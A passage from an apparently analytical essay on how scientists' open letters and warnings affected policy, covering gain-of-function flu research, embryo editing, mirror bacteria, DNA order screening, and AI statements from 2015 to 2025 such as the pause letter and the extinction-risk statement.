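| Embryo editing, March 2015 | Do not use edited embryos to start pregnancies | Scientists | First births, China, 2018 |
| Embryo editing, March 2019 | Declare a moratorium for a fixed period | Governments | No global moratorium; Chinese criminal law from 2021 |
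| Mirror life, December 2024 | Do not create mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders | US ban on federal funding, July 2026 |
| DNA orders, June 2026 | Make sellers screen orders and keep records | US Congress | Bills still pending in November 2026 |

### The influenza researchers' pause

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know which changes to the virus might start a pandemic, while critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start one. This work is known as gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give a pathogen new abilities.

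In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Like the biologists of 1974, they were giving up work they could have done themselves. But they defended the experiments and wanted time to explain the benefits. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their results within six months.

The pause lasted a year. According to Third World Network, a campaign group, the laboratories ended it in January 2013 and NIH reopened funding for the experiments the next month. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new rules for the research that February. Alarm about the experiments probably explains both the pause and the rules. The pause may have given officials time to write the rules, but the two sides still disagreed about whether anyone should do the experiments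 at all.

### The accidents of 2014

In December 2013 more than 50 researchers wrote to the European Commission, asking it to organise a briefing and formally weigh the risks and benefits of mutant flu research, according to Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*. In May 2014 Lipsitch and Galvani applied the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on human subjects, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They argued that experiments that put lives at risk are acceptable only if their benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. Neither the letter nor the paper stopped any funding.

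That summer American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. The CDC then admitted that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

On 14 July, within days of that last disclosure, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) issued a consensus statement on potential pandemic pathogens. The signers cited the three incidents and said that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. They argued that the risk of an accident with a newly created pandemic virus raised "grave new concerns". They wanted experiments that create such viruses curtailed until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits.

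The 18 original signers included former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the government's expert panel on dangerous research. The board had been idle for two years. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2014) noted that the statement appeared the day after news that NIH had dismissed 11 board members. Some signers had therefore recently lost an official way to give advice.

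A counter-statement followed within weeks. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* that 36 scientists, including Fouchier, had formed a group called Scientists for Science. The group said it was confident that research on dangerous pathogens could be done safely. It also argued that the benefits of such research are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes them hard to weigh against the risks. That is a fair point about basic research in general, but when the possible harm is a pandemic, uncertainty about the benefits is also a reason to doubt that they justify the risk.

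On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a review of gain-of-function research. During the review, the government would not fund new experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous, and it asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let about half of them continue.

The accidents best explain the timing. Critics had made the same case in December and May without success, but the government acted within four months of the accidents making the news. According to the minutes of NSABB's October 2014 meeting, the board's chair, Samuel Stanley, said the summer's incidents had "prompted calls for an assessment" of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens (NSABB 2014).

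But the accidents do not explain why the government paused gain-of-function research in particular, since none of the three came from a gain-of-function experiment. They pointed to careless storage and handling, which the government also moved to improve. The Cambridge group had linked those failures to the risks of creating new viruses. The government also paid for a long quantitative study of the risks and benefits, much as the group had asked.

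The accidents opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and the critics had a proposal ready. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and a leading member of the group, had already published the argument under his own name, so officials would probably have heard it without a joint statement. The signatures may have helped by showing that more than a few people shared the concern.

Even so, not all the signers wanted what the government did. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), two scientists wrote that they had signed the Cambridge statement but had never supported a moratorium. One of them had also signed the rival statement. They saw no contradiction, because both groups had called for discussion.

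### From review to prohibition

The funding pause ended in December 2017. New rules required a panel in the health department to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel reviewed only a handful.

Several of the 2014 critics kept working on the details of the rules. *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023) answered a White House request for comments on them. Lipsitch and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, were among the authors, and 22 others signed. They objected that the government's questions focused on the burden that stricter rules would place on scientists, which could lead officials to undervalue the reasons for having rules.

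The US government tightened the rules in 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the covid-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first cases appeared. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to make gain-of-function research a political issue, which scientists' statements had not done.

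In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to replace the 2024 rules within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might fall into these categories. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

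The policy leaves privately funded research for later legislation. It also keeps the 2025 suspensions in force until agencies set up the new system. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that these suspensions affect 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a policy against pandemics.

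The Cambridge group had asked for a halt while experts assessed the risks, but the 2026 policy is an open-ended ban with vague boundaries. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter controls for more than a decade, as saying that the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology was more critical, predicting that the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). The critics of 2014 kept the issue under discussion and supplied much of its vocabulary, but the pandemic and a change of president did far more to produce the ban.

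### Edited embryos

By 2015 a cheap technique called CRISPR had made it fairly easy to change genes in living cells. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 five scientists wrote in *Nature* that nobody should edit human embryos, even for research. A week later 18 others, including the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, asked in *Science* only that scientists strongly discourage attempts to produce children from edited embryos. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, were among the 18.

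In December 2015 an international summit in Washington, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. That month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials with edited embryos, and it has renewed the ban since. The scientists' calls came before the ban and may have drawn legislators' attention to the subject. But Congress did not need much persuading, because it had restricted federal funding for embryo research since the 1990s, mostly for reasons related to abortion.

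In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He had not signed the 2015 calls, and no funder or colleague could make him comply. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did, but they carried weak penalties. Several American scientists knew something of his plans. Some objected privately, but none stopped him or warned publicly about what he was doing.

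The scientists' advice may have made things worse, because it left more room for interpretation than the 1974 letter had. The 2015 summit set conditions for the clinical use of embryo editing instead of ruling it out, and in 2017 a report by the US academies said that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. He Jiankui cited that report in support of his work, although he did not meet its conditions.

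In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted each government to declare publicly that it would allow no pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Doudna did not sign, and no global moratorium followed.

China did pass a law under which anyone who implants an edited embryo has faced up to seven years in prison since March 2021. The births explain this law better than the moratorium call does. The health ministry published stricter draft rules in February 2019, a month before the call appeared. Chinese police also investigated He Jiankui, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Most other countries with relevant policies already prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos. Françoise Baylis, an ethicist who signed the 2019 call, and her colleagues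 found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with such policies prohibited these pregnancies and none expressly allowed them. Many of the prohibitions dated from before CRISPR.

The restraint is under pressure again. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing.

### Mirror life

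Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and predators recognise ordinary bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. Some members had spent years working towards creating such organisms. ZME Science reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had stopped her own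 research on mirror cells.

The warning had an unusual amount of organised follow-up. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, its co-authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to pay for meetings, and institutions including the US National Academies and the Institut Pasteur in Paris held their own. ECOticias, a Spanish news site, reports that nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement in February 2025, and that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published questions and answers on the subject, which describe mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible steps towards a living organism (WHO, 2026).

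The clearest effect on policy is a footnote in the US policy of July 2026, which counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so makes it ineligible for federal money. Trump's 2025 order listed the same seven outcomes as the policy but didn't mention mirror organisms, and few people outside the field had heard of them before the December 2024 warning. Officials almost certainly took the idea from the warning or the discussions that followed it. Without the warning, the policy would probably have come out at the same time, but without the footnote.

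A funding rule is much weaker than a law. Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law banning mirror life and that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense this early.

### Does it help to warn before there is an industry?

The mirror-life warning seems to support the view that scientists should speak up before anyone is making money from a technology. No company sells mirror bacteria, so none lobbied against the warning. Funders could refuse to support work on mirror bacteria without turning down any existing requests. By contrast, DuPont and other manufacturers resisted controls on CFCs for more than a decade.

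Embryo editing is a strong counterexample. It had no industry in 2015 either, yet one researcher ignored the calls within three years. The difference is how many people could do the work. Editing an embryo takes common laboratory skills and a cooperative fertility clinic. Building a mirror bacterium would take several specialised groups years of work, so a few refusals would hinder it much more. DuPont's eventual cooperation on CFCs also suggests that an industry can help by giving regulators only a few companies to deal with.

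This advantage may not last. United Nations University notes in a policy brief that laboratories have already built several mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Further progress could make the remaining steps cheaper and allow more people to carry them out.

Mirror molecules already have commercial uses. The body breaks down mirror proteins slowly, which could make them good drugs. BBC Science Focus notes that Sebastian Oehm, one of the warning's 38 authors, co-founded a company that works on them. The warning did not propose restricting this research, which made the warning easier for chemists to support. If scientists later decide that some of the research brings mirror bacteria too close to being made, agreement will be harder to reach because they will have to ask companies to give up products.

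It is also too soon to say whether the warning will stop people from making mirror bacteria, which is the most important measure of its success. The co-authors do not believe that anyone is trying to make them, so nobody has yet had a strong reason to defy the warning.

### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies online. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that such orders could be dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry. Companies began to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and to check who their customers were. In 2009 some companies formed a consortium to share voluntary standards.

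The first American rule with any force came in April 2024. It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

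In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI, a think tank, the bill would make screening compulsory for every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers, and would use audits and tests to catch companies that screened poorly.

The open letter supporting such a law appeared late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). It had 69 signers at publication, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology. The number later passed 120. Signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, along with biologists, former security officials and executives of DNA companies. The full text is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support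 of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The signers argued that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept most people from making biological weapons. They admitted that the evidence on present danger was "genuinely mixed" but thought the trend was clear. They also wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. That helped them recruit people who disagree about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts many claims about it, and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of AI companies.

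Few statements in earlier decades asked for anything so easy to turn into law. Congress already had a bill before it, the largest suppliers already screened orders, and the cost to honest customers was small. In an interview for *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, called the request "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

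The AI executives were also asking Congress to regulate another industry. Mandatory screening would cost their companies almost nothing, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they would accept limits than a similar letter about their own models would be. The DNA companies' support is more persuasive because the law would bind them, though they also had a commercial motive. Companies that screen must compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage, much as the Montreal Protocol had helped DuPont.

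Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) soon quoted the letter when he wrote on 24 June to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, about the biological risks of AI. This does not show that the letter changed anyone's vote, just as McCain's use of the climate scientists' letter in 2003 did not.

On 5 November the White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as considerably stronger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a security organisation whose chief executive signed the June letter. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software tested by a government standards agency. The rules take full effect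 in October 2027.

The letter deserves little credit for this policy, because the president had ordered it more than a year before the letter appeared. The 15-month delay means the letter could have hurried officials along, but there is no known record that it did. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the broader momentum for screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and several biosecurity incidents.

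The people behind these warnings overlap a good deal. Relman and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, signed the Cambridge statement, the mirror-life warning and the DNA letter. Both also helped write the detailed advice to the White House in 2023. They and their colleagues resemble one of Haas's epistemic communities more than most signers in this history do, because they share policy aims and keep talking to officials between statements. This makes it hard to separate the effect of any one letter from years of quieter work by the same people.

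The November policy does not meet the letter's main demand, a rule for the whole market. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and a future president could withdraw the policy. California legislators have considered a state law, Assembly Bill 1864, but a signer of the letter argued in The Scientist that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

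In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and whose leaders signed the letter. Their targets are a useful way to judge progress, because a law could pass without suppliers meeting them if nobody enforced it.

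The signers had asked Congress to act "this session". By mid-November 2026, bills were pending in both chambers, and NTI was urging their sponsors to combine them and aim for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

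## AI warnings from 2015 to 2025

AI researchers published seven prominent statements between 2015 and 2025. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2026 letter on DNA orders, had signed an appeal about AI in 2015. The heads of the leading AI companies usually signed statements that made no specific demands of their businesses, but not those that would have stopped their work.

| Date | Statement | Demand | Signers | Heads of leading AI companies |
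|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research letter | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | 11,251 | DeepMind's founders signed |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 | Hassabis signed |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | 23 principles for research, ethics and long-term risk | 5,720 | Hassabis and Sam Altman signed |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
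| May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Over 350 at launch | All three signed; Meta's leaders did not |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at launch | None of the three signed |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 | None of the three signed |

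The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, organised or hosted five of the seven statements. Most of the signature totals come from its *FLI Open Letters* and include people who signed long after the launch.

### The 2015 research letter

The first letter was mild and did not mention extinction. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked for AI systems that "do what we want them to do" and came with a list of research questions. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, put the number of initial signers at just over 70. Thousands more soon joined, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

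Within days of the letter, on 15 January 2015, Elon Musk announced $10 million in grants for the research it called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015). That July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Musk had signed the letter, but he probably did not need it to persuade him. He had attended the Puerto Rico conference that produced it, and the previous year he had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Nerlich (2023) in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. Still, the list of research questions gave him specific work to fund, much as a short list of priorities had helped climate scientists win research money.

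In December 2015 Musk and others announced $1 billion in funding for a new non-profit called OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, another signer, left Google to join it. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity. Within eight years, OpenAI had done more than any other organisation to speed up the AI race that later signers wanted to stop.

### Autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*. They predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years and become cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They conceded that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties, but thought it would also make going to war easier. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers in the field and more than 17,000 other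 people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots.

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, had already agreed to hold talks on the subject in Geneva. Toby Walsh, an organiser, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was intended to "help move the UN talks along". In December 2016 the members set up a formal group of experts. The letter may have helped, but campaign groups and several governments were already pressing for this before it appeared.

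In August 2017 Musk and 115 other specialists from 26 countries, mostly founders of robotics and AI companies, sent another appeal to the UN. In 2018 thousands of people pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Like many who joined the Star Wars boycott, many of them worked on subjects that no weapons programme was likely to fund, so they gave up little by pledging.

The Geneva group decides by consensus, so any military power can stall it. It agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019 and then made little progress. Delegates also struggled to settle what counts as "meaningful human control", a phrase the 2015 signers had not defined. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution calling the problem urgent. By then both sides in Ukraine were using drones, and some could finish an attack by themselves after losing contact with their operators.

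On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat, a newsletter on UN affairs, reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The scientists' signatures explain little of this. Members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any comparable campaign by researchers, probably because armies had less use for such lasers. The 2015 letter got wide press coverage and gave campaigners famous names to quote, but it could not change how much the major powers wanted autonomous weapons.

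### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The researchers agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that people should plan for catastrophic risks from AI.

The 2017 Asilomar conference on AI had little in common with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA besides its location. The biologists had agreed on a list of experiments to postpone, and NIH could enforce their recommendations through its grants. The AI researchers made no such list, and private companies funded much of the work in their field. The clearest official response came in 2018, when California's legislature endorsed the conference's principles in a resolution that imposed no duties on anyone.

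Researchers had more influence when they sat on official committees. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits them with contributing to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. It also reports that Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, strongly indicated that the European Union would base its planned AI law on the work of such experts.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on sale could continue.

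Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first total of signatures on the FLI letter, over 1,100, on 29 March. Bengio signed, as did the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, and The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign. FLI had not checked every name, and the early list included a fake signature in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

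The signers of the pause letter were much less united than the headlines suggested. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of these respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line."

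Most signatories wanted to get the attention of either the public or regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slowed down alone would fall behind. The signatories' worries included misinformation, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few large companies.

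The study was a class project with a small sample, and people with doubts may have been more willing to talk. It still weakens the letter as evidence of what experts believed. The 31,810 signatures can't all be read as support for a pause, or for the view that AI might wipe out humanity.

The main objection to the letter came within days from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research it had cited. They replied that it dwelt on imaginary dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The interviews indicate that many signers had the same concerns. FLI made the disagreement look wider than it was by presenting those concerns under a demand about future systems.

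No leading laboratory paused. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, its planned rival to GPT-4. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in April that the company had not started training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail. Musk had registered his own AI company two weeks before the letter's date, and it released its first chatbot that November. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for FLI in *The Pause Letter* that if anything the companies had "sped up". Reiner suspected they might have moved even faster without the letter, though nobody can check that.

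### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy, so people who had disagreed about the pause could sign together. Hinton, who had just left Google, signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that no leaders from Meta signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided fake names like those on the pause letter.

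*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, expressed the hope that the statement would bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming absurd. This was an agenda-setting aim, so a fair test of the statement should begin with whether it made extinction risk easier to discuss.

Critics called the sentence vague. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, that anyone who saw a specific path to extinction should explain it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. In July more than 1,300 people signed a counter-statement from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, calling AI a force for good.

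Others suspected the companies' motives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference", and that Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, noted that some signers could enact a pause themselves. Some evidence supports this suspicion. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government should license powerful models, which could have put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law. Meta's absence also fits its commercial interests, since it was giving its models away and had the most to lose from licensing.

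Self-interest does not explain why Hinton or the many academics signed. It is a better reason not to treat the executives' signatures as a promise. The executives continued building AI after agreeing that the risk deserved priority.

### Attention

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the extinction-risk statement the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, but doubts that talk of extinction can build a movement strong enough to change policy. By 8 June 2023, Nerlich could find more than 2,000 English-language articles that mentioned AI and existential risk, about 200 of them in British newspapers. But those totals include articles from as far back as the 2000s, and the numbers began rising around 2017.

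The attention may have come from the release of ChatGPT rather than from expert warnings. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using language about danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the release to 44.8 per cent afterwards. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) dates the increase in debate articles in Sweden to January 2023, two months before the pause letter, and most of that increase concerned short-term risks.

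Opinion polls also make it hard to isolate the statement's effect. In February 2022, 7 per cent of Britons named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Soon after the statement, 17 per cent did, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number* (2023), but the polls were fifteen months apart and ChatGPT came out in between. Respondents were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetimes. Agreement with the statement also varied depending on who was polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement's wording, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did.

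Some critics feared that warnings of extinction would crowd out discussion of present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 47,731 negative effects of AI from news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the six categories of risk in the paper, existential risk was the fifth most common, ahead of only environmental damage. Extinction warnings are therefore unlikely to have displaced most coverage of present harms, though a total covering almost three years could hide a burst of attention in mid-2023. Experiments have also tested whether such warnings distract individual readers from present harms.

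### Who moved first in 2023

Several of the policies people associate with the two statements were already under way. In the table, foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | UK announces a foundation model taskforce; leading members of the European Parliament circulate draft rules for general-purpose AI |
| 29 March | Pause letter makes the news; UK publishes a white paper that favours light regulation |
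| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the letter |
| 24 April | UK gives its taskforce £100 million |
| 11 May | European Parliament committees approve rules for foundation models |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction-risk statement |
| June | Sunak announces a summit and a new head for the taskforce |
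| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The extinction-risk statement came too late to influence the British taskforce's funding or the European committees' vote. The pause letter preceded both, but European governments had already included general-purpose AI in their draft of the AI Act in December 2022.

The best documentary evidence of influence comes from Brussels. Twelve legislators, including the two leading the work on the AI Act, wrote an open letter of their own (European Parliament, 2023). They "took note" of the pause letter, shared some of its concerns and disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models and asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, to convene a global summit. One of the two, Dragoş Tudorache, told reporters that the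 call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but a useful signal, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*. In their letter, though, the legislators said that AI's rapid improvement and the public's access to powerful AI had made them reconsider. The pause letter probably strengthened their position in a debate they had already begun.

Leaders quoted the extinction-risk statement more directly. In September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and proposed a scientific panel like the IPCC. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats this as proof that the industry had pushed proven harms out of official thinking. The rest of the speech suggests otherwise, since she went straight on to urge legislators to finish the AI Act, most of which deals with present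 uses such as hiring and policing.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, also quoted the statement when he announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 26 October. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk, but argued that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were warning about it. The identity of the signatories evidently mattered more to him than their number. But he had met executives from three of those developers before the statement appeared. The official account of that meeting, reproduced on an online forum in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists "existential threats" among the topics discussed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, adds that the executives argued for a British-led summit.

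So access is a strong rival explanation in Britain, as it was for the atomic scientists. Sunak also wanted a global role for the country after Brexit, and a House of Lords committee had proposed an AI summit as early as 2018. In Washington, Biden and his vice president, Kamala Harris, had met company heads on 4 May. Bruce Reed, a White House official, later told the Associated Press that Biden saw more reasons to worry about AI after watching a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI.

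Two comparisons suggest that ChatGPT mattered more than either statement. Many of the same people had signed the 2015 letter and the 2017 principles, but governments had done little about advanced AI. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a final version into force that August. Its officials were mainly concerned with controlling content, so a government could regulate chatbots quickly without fearing human extinction.

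The statements' most plausible effect was to change the purpose of the British effort. When the government gave the taskforce £100 million, it spoke of "sovereign capabilities" and the adoption of safe and reliable models. In June it turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. By October Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The signers had made it respectable to spend the money on extreme risks, though they had not secured the money itself. Without the statements, Britain would probably still have held a summit, but with less on the agenda about losing control of AI.

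That agenda drew objections. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes civil society groups meeting at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit, and complaining that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. More than 100 organisations and individuals had already called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. Harris made a milder form of the objection in London, asking whether it is not "existential for him" when an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Delegates themselves concluded that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk.

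### What lasted

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on AI safety. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and stressed investment. The US vice president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit.

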